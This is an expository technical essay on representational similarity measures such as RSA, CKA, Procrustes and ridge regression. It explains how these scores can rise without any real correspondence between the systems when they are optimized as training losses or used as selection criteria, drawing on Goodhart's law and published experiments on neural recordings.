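# How representational similarity scores fail when they are optimized

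## The scores and the ways they become targets

A representational similarity score measures how alike two systems' internal responses are when both receive the same inputs. The systems can be two brains, two artificial neural networks, or a brain and a network. Neuroscientists use these scores to find which network best models a given brain area. Machine learning researchers use them to compare layers across networks that differ in size, design, or initial random weights.

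Representational similarity scores were first used to measure how closely two systems correspond. Researchers now also optimize them, either by adding a score to a network's training objective or by ranking networks by score and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They hope a higher score will bring a closer correspondence between the network and the brain, person or other network it is compared with. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, distinguishes measuring the alignment of two systems from bringing them into a common space and from increasing their alignment. When a score used for measuring becomes the quantity to increase, it can rise without the systems corresponding any more closely.

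### Representations as matrices

In what follows, a "representation" is a matrix that records how strongly each unit in a system responds to each input in a fixed list, called the stimulus set. The matrix has one row per stimulus and one column per unit. A unit may be an artificial neuron, a recorded biological neuron or a voxel in a brain scan. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one recording of 168 neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, over 3,200 image presentations, which gives a matrix with 3,200 rows and 168 columns. The matrix for a network layer that receives the same images might have several thousand columns.

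Comparing the two matrices column by column makes no sense, because the numbers of columns differ, and even where they agree, column 7 of one doesn't correspond to column 7 of the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers normally treat the order of the units as arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's units, and their connections to match, leaves the network the same. Worse, what one neuron does in the first system may correspond to a mixture of many neurons in the second.

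There are two ways around this. One is to compare stimuli instead of units, by measuring, within each system, how similar the responses to every pair of stimuli are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as its key insight. The similarities form a square table whose size depends only on the number of stimuli, so the tables of any two systems can be compared directly. The other way is to fit a transformation that maps one representation onto the other and measure the remaining mismatch.

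### Five scores

Here $X$ is the target representation to match, and $Y$ is the model's representation of the same stimuli. Each column of both matrices is centered to have mean zero. The inner product $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal axes).

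Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, starts from a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each system, the table of distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli. With $v(D)$ for the entries below the diagonal, written out as one long list,

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big).$$

A high value means that pairs of stimuli that are far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other. Researchers can choose both the distance measure and the type of correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed RSA in neuroscience in 2008, built the tables from Pearson correlations and compared them using Spearman rank correlation.

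Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses inner products in place of distances. The table of inner products between the responses to all pairs of stimuli is the Gram matrix, $XX^\top$ for the target and $YY^\top$ for the model, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}.$$

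It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the Gram matrices agree up to an overall scale.

Angular Procrustes distance belongs to the second family. It rotates or reflects the model's representation by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ until it fits the target as well as it can, then takes the angle that remains:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\ \arccos\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi/2}.$$

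A score of 1 means that a rotation or reflection, plus a change of overall scale, makes the two coincide. (If one matrix has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference.)

Normalized Bures similarity, or NBS, is the cosine of that same angle:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}.$$

It ranks models exactly as angular Procrustes does but spaces them differently. It differs from the second formula for CKA mainly in the choice of norm, which matters a good deal.

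Ridge regression allows any linear map $B$ from the model's units to the target's, with a penalty $\gamma$ on large weights:

$$B^*=\arg\min_B \|X-YB\|_F^2+\gamma\|B\|_F^2,\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\|X-YB^*\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means weighted sums of model units reproduce every target unit, and 0 means they do no better than guessing each unit's average. Researchers usually fit $B$ on some of the stimuli and compute $R^2$ on the rest. Unlike the other scores, this one depends on which system is used to predict the other, so a model may predict a brain area well even if the brain area predicts the model badly.

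### A case small enough to do by hand

Take three stimuli and two units per system, with column means already subtracted.

| | Target unit 1 | Target unit 2 | Model unit 1 | Model unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| truck | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The target's first unit separates the animals from the truck and its second unit separates the cat from the dog. Both model units do the first job and neither does the second, so the model's responses to cat and dog are identical. The Gram matrices are

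$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\0&2&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-4\\2&2&-4\\-4&-4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives 72. Their Frobenius norms are $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.32$ and 12. So CKA is $72/(6.32\times 12)\approx 0.95$, even though the model entirely lacks one of the target's two distinctions.

The other scores for the same two matrices are below. RSA uses Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, and the regression uses no penalty and no held-out stimuli.

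| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| RSA | 1.00 |
| linear CKA | 0.95 |
| NBS | 0.87 |
| regression $R^2$ | 0.75 |
| angular Procrustes score | 0.67 |

RSA gives a perfect score because in both systems the cat–dog distance is the shortest and the two distances to the truck are equal, which is all that a perfect correlation requires here. This is an extreme case, since there are only three pairs. The column also should not be read as a ranking from lenient to strict, because 0.67 on one scale and 0.95 on another are not directly comparable. Cloos and colleagues looked for a common threshold for a good score and found that it varied with both the measure and the dataset.

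### Three routes to a higher score

The most direct way to optimize a score is gradient descent. CKA, NBS, Procrustes and regression scores are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would change the score and adjust the weights accordingly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes recent work that puts alignment metrics into custom loss functions, including a 2023 project that used CKA to make a network's representations more similar to recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex.

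A score can be optimized through selection alone, without gradients. A laboratory might train twenty networks and write up the one with the best score, or a whole field might do the same through a public ranking such as Brain-Score, which orders networks by their match to primate data. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports a state-of-the-art Brain-Score for visual area V4 in the rest of its title. Reporting this is not improper, but when a high score makes a network more likely to be published, the published networks are a sample selected partly for their scores.

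In the third route, researchers leave the network unchanged and choose how to measure similarity. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages, including at least 12 variants of CKA. When they compared recurrent networks with recordings from monkeys doing the same tasks, which networks scored as most similar to the neurons depended on the measure. Anyone who computes several variants and reports the most favourable result has therefore optimized the score, possibly without noticing. Papers also do not always state which variant they used. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* notes that the CKA studies it discusses did not specify using the debiased estimator. The choice of stimuli can also affect the score. The dual-stream Transformer paper computed CKA between versions of its own network on Imagenette, which contains ten easily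 classified categories from ImageNet's thousand. Harder or more varied images might have given different values.

### The general form of a similarity loss

Training towards a target nearly always has the same shape. To the loss for the network's ordinary job one adds a penalty for dissimilarity:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big(1-s(X,Y)\big).$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score with maximum 1, and the second term is the similarity loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that loss. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, training trades more task performance for a better match.

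In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used similarity to mouse brains as a training target. They recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at grayscale photographs, and turned the responses into a table of cosine similarities between images. They then trained an image classifier on a different set of pictures, CIFAR-10, and added a loss term that penalized the squared difference between the network's similarity for a pair of images and the mice's (after an arctanh transformation, which stretches out values near −1 and 1). They point out that this penalty comes close to CKA as long as the similarities stay away from the extremes, though it is not literally $1-s$. Because the penalty could act only on pictures with neural data, the network processed a batch of CIFAR images for the task in each training step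 and then a batch of image pairs that the mice had seen.

Li and colleagues also computed the target similarities from predicted neural responses rather than recorded ones. The mice saw most images only once and single responses are very noisy, so the researchers first trained another network to predict the neurons' responses. They used trainable weights to spread the comparison over five layers instead of choosing beforehand which layer should resemble visual cortex. In their preliminary analysis, one layer ended up dominating.

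The task term can be something other than classification. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fine-tunes a network that predicts a person's brain scan from an image. A frozen copy of the original network serves as teacher to keep the predictions close to the originals, while the similarity term pulls the pattern of similarities among predicted scans towards human similarity judgments, as estimated by a separate model, DreamSim. The roughly 9,000 images form some 40 million pairs.

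People optimize representational similarity for different reasons. Small changes to an image that people hardly notice can change a network's answer, and Li and colleagues hoped that a network with more brain-like features would have some of the brain's robustness to such changes. Their penalty supplies an inductive bias, which is a preference among the many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Muttenthaler and colleagues list other motives. Cognitive scientists want networks that predict human judgments better, and neuroscientists want working models of brain function. Engineers want to transfer the abilities of a large network to a small one that takes less computation to run, which is called distillation. Some of these users want a closer match for its own sake, while the rest want it as a means to something else.

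### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary management and observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

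Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the name "Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms. In their setup, someone cares about a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, so they act on a proxy $M$, for example by keeping only the cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold. For similarity scores, the cases are networks, $M$ is the score, and $G$ is whatever correspondence the researcher had in mind.

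*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant, but it is unavoidable. If $M=G+\text{noise}$, then selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If we score two hundred networks against the same noisy recording, the one with the highest score is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too.

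In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the cases people have examined, but optimization leads outside that range, where either a rough approximation no longer holds or the relation itself is different. For example, among networks from ordinary training, a higher CKA with visual cortex may well go along with more human-like errors. We can infer little from this about a network trained by gradient descent to reach a CKA of 0.99.

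*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose that training networks to recognize objects makes them both more brain-like and more robust. Brain similarity and robustness will then be correlated. But using a loss term to increase brain similarity directly bypasses the object recognition training, so it may not make the networks more robust.

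*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a benchmark's maintainers want better models of the brain, but a competing team wants first place, so it picks whichever layer happens to score best on the public data.

The variants that apply differ among the three routes. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they can occur even when no one changes a network's weights. Training on a similarity loss is an intervention in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, which adds the causal variant. The adversarial variant applies mostly to rankings, because it requires an agent with a competing goal, and gradient descent is not such an agent.

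How much harm to expect from optimizing a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* analyses the model $M=G+\xi$, where the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$, and finds only a very weak effect when $\xi$ follows a normal distribution. When $\xi$ has heavier tails than the goal (rare but enormous errors), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top values, and further optimization does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts such results into benign, weak and strong regimes. These results do not apply directly to similarity scores, because they concern distributions with no upper limit, while CKA cannot exceed 1. It still matters how many of the highest-scoring networks are there because of the correspondence and how many because of the error.

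### Geometry, information and function

Answering that requires saying what $G$ is, and a similarity score can stand for at least three different things.

Two systems share geometry when the same pairs of stimuli are close together and the same pairs are far apart in both. RSA, CKA, NBS and Procrustes all measure some form of shared geometry.

Shared information means that whatever a simple fitted classifier or regression can read out of the target, it can also read out of the model. A high CKA doesn't guarantee this. In the toy case, the model has a CKA of 0.95 but carries no information about the difference between cat and dog. Cloos and colleagues also found a loss of information using real recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze. They constructed artificial responses whose CKA with the neurons was close to 1, but a decoder recovered the monkey's current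 task less accurately from these responses than from the neurons. Regression scores come closer to measuring information, but they weight it by how much of the target's variance it accounts for, so a missing faint signal can leave the score almost unchanged.

Two representations share function when the rest of the system does the same thing with them, so that outputs, errors and behaviour agree. Shared information does not guarantee shared function, because an experimenter's decoder may pick up a variable that the network's own later layers never use. Shared function also does not require shared geometry. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) cut a trained network at a layer and rejoined the halves through a linear map that at first changed nothing. Training then lowered the CKA across the join, while the usual classification loss protected performance. CKA fell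 below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. When the same paper joined the halves of separately trained networks, average CKA at the join was about 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another. Klabunde and colleagues state that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference, but networks that behave alike may have quite dissimilar representations.

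Many similarity losses are defined on the geometry of a model's representations, although the people who use them want to improve its performance. Li and colleagues, for example, applied their penalty to the pairwise similarities of 5,000 grayscale photographs to improve accuracy on noisy versions of different pictures.

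## What each score cannot see

Li and colleagues' penalty stays the same under any change to the network that preserves the similarities between pairs of photographs. Every representational similarity score is unchanged by some transformations of a representation, and the set of these transformations is the score's invariance class.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations after which one would still call the two representations equivalent. Which transformations qualify depends on the use. In some word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), each column is a scale between opposites such as "dark" and "bright". Rotating the embedding mixes these scales, so a score that ignores rotations is wrong for this use, though it may be suitable for others.

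### The invariance classes

The scores introduced earlier do not change under the following changes to the model's representation. Adding a constant to a unit's responses also leaves all of them unchanged, because the constant cancels out in distances and centering the columns removes it.

| Score | Changes to the model that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| linear CKA, NBS, angular Procrustes | rotations and reflections; multiplying all responses by one positive number |
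| RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation | the same, plus anything that multiplies all distances by one positive number or adds one constant to them |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation | the same, plus anything that keeps the distances in the same order |
| regression without a penalty | any invertible linear map |
| ridge regression with a fixed penalty | rotations and reflections |

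The orthogonal maps are rotations and reflections, including any reordering of the units. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions, squeeze others and shear the cloud of points, as long as it flattens no direction completely. The regression score is unchanged by such a map only when it is applied to the predictor, as a table in Kornblith and colleagues notes. Stretching some directions of the target alters $R^2$ because it changes how much each direction contributes to the total.

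The original form of RSA doesn't quite fit the table. Its Pearson correlations subtract each stimulus's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average and therefore the score. But doubling the whole response to a single stimulus doesn't change the score.

Rank-based RSA ignores any change that preserves the order of the pairwise distances, and such changes can be large. For example, four stimuli might lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the target, and at 0, 10, 21 and 500 in the model. The six distances have the same order in both, so Spearman RSA is exactly 1, even though the fourth stimulus is so far out in the model that the other three nearly coincide by comparison. Pearson correlation of the same distances gives 0.88, and linear CKA gives 0.86. Ranks change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize a rank-based score directly, and this insensitivity matters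 mostly when people use such a score to select networks.

### Flat directions in the loss

Suppose a score is the same for $Y$ and for $YQ$, whatever the orthogonal matrix $Q$. The similarity loss is then constant over this whole family of representations, and its gradient never points along the family. A very small rotation changes $Y$ by $YA$, where $A$ is antisymmetric ($A^\top=-A$), so

$$\langle \nabla_Y s,\; YA\rangle = 0\quad\text{for every antisymmetric } A.$$

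A layer with 1,000 units has $1000\times 999/2 = 499{,}500$ independent rotations of this kind, provided its responses use all 1,000 dimensions. Its representation of 5,000 images has five million entries, so the similarity loss is flat along about a tenth of the directions in which the representation could change. For unpenalized regression, which permits any invertible map, the fraction is a fifth. Where the network ends up along these directions must depend on something else, perhaps the task loss or the random starting weights.

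For example, suppose a layer with two units responds to every picture of a cat with $(1,0)$ and to every picture of a dog with $(-1,0)$, and there are as many cats as dogs. The readout labels a picture "cat" when the first number is positive. Now rotate the representation by 180 degrees, so that cats sit at $(-1,0)$ and dogs at $(1,0)$. The distance between any two pictures stays the same. RSA, CKA, NBS, angular Procrustes and unpenalized regression all give a perfect score of 1, but if the readout stays frozen, it labels every picture incorrectly.

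Klabunde and colleagues also note that if a score that ignores the order of units were applied to a classifier's final layer, it would count two networks as equivalent even when they put all their probability on different classes.

In ordinary training the rotated solution would not last, because the task loss acts on the same network. It would flip the sign of the readout's weight or, if the readout were frozen, push the representation back. So the example shows only that the similarity term does not rule out the rotation by itself. The rotation is a real danger when no task loss applies, for instance if someone trained a layer on similarity alone and then attached it to fixed later layers. Even then, it would harm only shared function, leaving shared geometry and shared information intact, since a newly fitted classifier would label every picture correctly.

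### Why not permit every linear map?

There is a reasonable argument for the widest class in the table. If a layer's responses $Y$ feed a next layer that computes $\sigma(YW+\beta)$, then replacing $Y$ with $YA$ and the weights $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible $A$, leaves the output unchanged. Since the next layer can compute the same output from either set of responses, the argument is that a score should not distinguish them.

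Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score is invariant to invertible linear maps of one representation, and that representation has at least as many units as there are stimuli, then the score is the same for every such representation whose responses to the stimuli are linearly independent. Any random layer that is wide enough therefore scores as well as the best model of the brain. To prove the theorem, they take two such response matrices, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and add rows to each to form square, invertible matrices $Y_1'$ and $Y_2'$. The matrix $A=(Y_1')^{-1}Y_2'$ is invertible and satisfies $Y_1A=Y_2$, so both representations must get the same score.

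The cat, dog and truck example shows this on a small scale. Centering removes one dimension, so two units can be enough to fit three stimuli perfectly. In the original example, the two model units were identical and regression $R^2$ was 0.75. If the second unit's response to the cat changes from 1 to 1.01 and its response to the dog changes from 1 to 0.99, the difference between the two units separates cat from dog slightly, and the regression can multiply that difference by 100. $R^2$ rises to 1.00, while CKA stays at 0.95.

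In training, the relevant number of stimuli is often the batch size. If a batch holds 128 pictures and the layer's 1,000 units give linearly independent responses to them, an unpenalized regression refit on each batch scores 1 before any learning, so the loss is flat everywhere. A ridge penalty helps because it penalizes the large weights needed to amplify a faint difference.

The second objection is that undoing $A$ in the next layer's weights preserves what the network computes now, but not how it will learn. Even in a linear network, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance in its input, so stretching or squeezing those directions changes how the network trains. Rotations don't have this effect in linear networks. In nonlinear networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of possible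 training runs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues add that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information a score should keep.

They therefore argue that a score should be invariant to orthogonal maps and uniform scaling, and nothing more. Adding invariance to separate scaling of each unit would make the score invariant to every invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. Mutual information is worse still. It is invariant to any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones, so it is the same between any two layers of a network whose every layer is invertible.

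They also tested the choice of class by training ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random weights and checking how often each score paired a layer with the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time and regression 45.4%. They also tried five versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units in two systems that correlate best with each other. Plain CCA permits invertible linear maps on both sides. The best of the five versions reached 15.1%.

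The result was less clear for Transformers, which the same researchers had trained to translate English into German. They measured each sublayer's responses at four points. At three of them, a plain version of CCA identified the right sublayer more often than linear CKA did, with the largest gap being 95% to 74%. The stimuli were 75,804 word tokens, enough that the layers' width was not a problem. I think the theorem is decisive when stimuli are scarce, but the evidence for the narrower class is mixed when they are plentiful.

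### Identical outputs and a CKA of 0.20

With a narrow class, a score can fall when nothing of consequence has changed. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives an extreme example. A layer carries two features that are uncorrelated over the stimuli and have equal variance. Network A has $M$ units that all compute the first feature and one unit that computes the second. Network B has one unit for the first and $M$ for the second. Each network splits the outgoing weight of its duplicated feature equally among the copies, so the next layer receives exactly the same input in both.

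Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two features' centered responses, scaled to length 1. The Gram matrices are

$$K_A = M\,u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top,\qquad K_B = u_1u_1^\top + M\,u_2u_2^\top .$$

Because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal, the inner product of the two matrices is $M+M$, and each has a squared Frobenius norm of $M^2+1$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

CKA is 1 with one copy of each feature, 0.80 at $M=2$, about 0.20 at $M=10$ and 0.02 at $M=100$. NBS for the same pair is $2\sqrt M/(M+1)$, which falls more slowly and is still 0.57 at $M=10$. Unpenalized regression gives 1 in both directions for every $M$.

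If A were the target and B the model, a CKA loss at $M=10$ would add a penalty of $0.80\lambda$ for a difference that doesn't affect the output. Training could reduce this penalty by turning copies of the second feature into copies of the first, which would not improve performance on the task.

The effect doesn't depend on duplicates either. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the Gram matrix but not the network's output.

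When the target is a brain, the number of copies depends partly on where the experimenter put the electrodes. Neurons with similar preferences often lie close together in the cortex, so an array in one spot records many near-duplicates. Yamins and Nayebi consider an idealized area made of $K$ equally strong patches with unrelated geometries. If the array covers only one patch, the cosine between the whole area's similarity table and the recorded sample's is $1/\sqrt K$. With four patches, a model identical to the entire area would score 0.5 against the recording, and it could raise its score by becoming less like the area and more like the patch. Recording more neurons from the same patch would not correct this.

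These cases show that a low CKA can be harmless. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees good Procrustes and regression fits on the same stimuli. This guarantee is weak in practice because their general bound on the mismatch shrinks only with the fourth root of $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. To make the bound ten times smaller, $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ has to become 10,000 times smaller.

### Matching unit to unit

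Some researchers think that even orthogonal maps are too permissive. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, focus on the tuning of single units, which is how each unit's response varies across stimuli. Much of classical neuroscience concerns tuning, such as the discovery of neurons in the cat visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of units and can erase this tuning. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, hardly any trace of its edge detectors remained. CKA and Procrustes still score the original and rotated layers as identical.

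Their distance compares columns. Let $x_i$ be the responses of unit $i$ in one system and $y_j$ those of unit $j$ in the other, with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units in all. Then

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where $P$ is a table of non-negative matching weights in which every row sums to $1/N_x$ and every column to $1/N_y$. If the systems are the same size, the best $P$ pairs the units off one to one. If not, a unit may divide its weight among several partners. A related score replaces the squared distance by the correlation between units and maximizes the total.

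The constraint on the columns prevents any one unit from being the match for every unit in the other system. Without it, each unit could take its best match in the other system, and a very wide layer would resemble almost anything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two networks of three units each that have nothing in common, and a third network of six units. Each small network scores a perfect 1 against the large one under best-match pairing, but 0.5 under soft matching. Anyone optimizing the best-match score could therefore raise it just by adding units.

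Reordering the units doesn't change the soft matching score, nor does changing the overall scale after normalization, but a general rotation can. Soft matching does detect the flipped cats and dogs, because the first unit switches from preferring one to preferring the other. But it penalizes harmless copies at least as much as CKA does. In Yamins and Nayebi's example, the correlation version of the score is $2/(M+1)$, or 0.18 at $M=10$, because most copies have to be paired with a unit they are uncorrelated with.

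Khosla and Williams use a comparison with the human brain as evidence that the stricter measure is useful. They compared four networks trained to classify objects, two convolutional and two containing Transformers, with brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 images. The scans covered three high-level visual pathways, of which only the ventral one is traditionally associated with recognizing objects. Regression scores were nearly the same across networks and pathways. Soft matching scores were highest for the ventral pathway and, within it, were higher for the convolutional networks than for those containing Transformers.

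The second result agrees with what many neuroscientists would expect. Because that expectation is the main reason to prefer the result, using it as proof that soft matching is more accurate would be circular. The sample of networks is also small. Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so the comparison doesn't directly measure single-neuron tuning.

The drawbacks of permitting a wide or narrow class of transformations depend on how the representation is used afterwards. If later layers are trained along with it, penalizing rotations or copies is mostly a hindrance. If those layers are fixed, or if the aim is to predict which neuron responds to which picture, a score that permits rotations fails to measure part of what matters.

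### Do trained networks use this freedom?

The examples above show that representation and function can vary independently, not that they usually do. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks exactly and simulated nonlinear ones. They found similar representations without similar function, and the reverse. But networks that tolerate noise in their weights had much less freedom in their representations, which had to be specific to the task. Noise would matter in a linear network because if one layer shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the next has to amplify it a hundredfold, along with any error in the first layer's weights.

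Experiments on image classifiers suggest that even the choice of axes is not arbitrary. Khosla and Williams compared pairs of trained networks while gradually rotating one of them away from its own units. The soft matching correlation fell steadily as the rotation grew. This held for early and late layers, and for networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or training images. Individual units were thus more alike across networks than expected by chance, though far from identical. This is probably because functions like ReLU act on each unit separately, so the next layer's weights cannot undo a rotation applied before the ReLU.

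Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift takes one exactly onto the other, and strongly aligned if the units themselves correspond, up to order and scale. A ReLU unit creates a kink in the network's function at the point where it switches on, and an invertible linear map cannot remove a kink. They use this in their main theorem to show that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU step, the units that matter for the task must correspond. If a task requires at least $m$ such units in a layer of $d$, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units have a partner. They also prove that, for networks without redundant units and outside a negligible set of exceptional weights, weak alignment at the last layer implies strong alignment in the layers before it.

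They conclude from this that the choice of metric matters little when the task is hard enough. They note that raw RSA and CKA are exceptions, because duplicating or rescaling units still changes those scores, and they propose removing such differences before comparing. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether real brains lack redundant units. The approximate version of the second theorem multiplies the error by a constant at every layer, so the guarantee may become vacuous in a deep network.

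The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, regression scores should track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. An earlier comparison by Bo and colleagues in 2024 found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the many networks in the comparison that had random filters and performed poorly, and they leave the test on good networks to future work. Their theorems concern networks that solve the task, so they do not cover a network that has gained similarity but lost task performance, which a large $\lambda$ can produce.

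## Raising or lowering a score by gradient descent

The similarity score between a model and a brain typically lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and a researcher who has raised it from 0.6 to 0.9 wants to know what the model has gained. Cloos and colleagues studied this using a matrix of random numbers instead of a model. They treated every entry as adjustable and used gradient descent to raise the matrix's similarity score with a brain recording.

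### From noise to a near-perfect score

The matrix $Y$ has the same shape as the recording $X$, and its entries start as random draws from a standard normal distribution. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, changes all the entries slightly at each step to raise the chosen score, and stops when the score passes a threshold near 1. The regression score depends on a fitted map, so Cloos and colleagues also differentiated through the fitting, so that each step accounts for how the best map will shift when the data change.

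During the optimization, they tested what the artificial responses encoded by training a logistic regression classifier to recover a variable from the experiment, such as the direction in which the monkey was reaching, and measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. For recordings with a time course, they fitted a separate classifier at each time step and averaged the accuracies. The artificial responses start as random numbers, which contain no information about the experiment, so the classifier's accuracy starts at chance. If the score is a good guide to that variable, the classifier should do about as well on the artificial responses as on the real neurons by the time the score nears 1.

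The targets were five recordings from monkeys, which Cloos and colleagues name after the first author and year of the original experiment.

| Recording | Brain area | Size of matrix | Variable to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mante 2013 | prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | whether to attend to the color or the motion of dots |
| Siegel 2015 | frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | the same |
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | primary motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | direction of reach, out of eight |
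| Majaj 2015 | inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | category of the object shown, out of eight |
| Freeman 2013 | visual areas V1 and V2 | 270 × 205 | whether the image was a texture or noise |

When the data have a time course, each row of the data matrix is one time step of one trial or experimental condition. For the first two recordings, the columns are the principal components that together explain 99% of the variance, which made the optimization faster than using all 727 neurons in the first recording and all 1,220 in the second.

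### How high is high enough

The earlier frontal eye field example, in which CKA came close to 1 without good decoding, comes from the Siegel 2015 data. Unregularized regression failed there in the same way. Its score on this recording also starts high, because a matrix of pure noise with 278 columns and only 462 rows is expected to fit about 278/461, or 60%, of the variance by chance.

Cloos and colleagues compared the scores by noting the value each had reached when the classifier's accuracy was 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the neurons. On the Mante 2013 data, this value ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between recordings for a single measure. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 (0.71 on the NBS scale) was enough on Mante 2013, but Siegel 2015 required about 0.8 (0.95 on NBS). A threshold of 0.5 established on Mante 2013 would therefore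 have been too low for Siegel 2015, even though the monkeys did similar tasks and the classifier had to recover the same variable.

A ridge penalty and cross-validation do not always solve the problem. Cloos and colleagues repeated the optimization on Siegel 2015 with different penalty strengths. They fitted the map on four fifths of the experimental conditions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated through all five parts. For some penalty strengths, the score came near 1 even though the artificial responses encoded the task variables less well than the neurons did.

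Cross-validation normally works because nobody adjusts the model to the held-out data. Here, gradient descent maximizes the held-out score itself, so it also adjusts the artificial responses to the held-out conditions. A network trained on a cross-validated regression score would have the same problem unless the researchers kept additional stimuli out of the training entirely.

Some of the optimized matrices instead allowed the classifier to recover the variable better than the original neurons did. Optimization may have removed noise from the recording. Cloos and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on Mante 2013 by deleting the recording's low-variance principal components. Accuracy rose slightly, but not to the level of a matrix optimized to an angular Procrustes score of 0.9. They suspect a more complex form of denoising and leave the question open.

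They also tracked how well the artificial data captured each principal component of the recording. Under every score, the data captured the largest component first. It captured the smaller ones much later under CKA than under angular Procrustes, and the next section derives why. If the artificial data is missing a task variable, the recording therefore probably carries that variable in its smaller components.

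*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) rules out this kind of loss by defining representational similarity through the task of reconstructing the input itself. Two representations that are similar in this sense are also similar for every task whose answer the input determines. But the condition is very strict, and two good classifiers would fail it if they discarded different details that are irrelevant to their task. None of the scores used here requires anything like it, so none of them comes with that guarantee.

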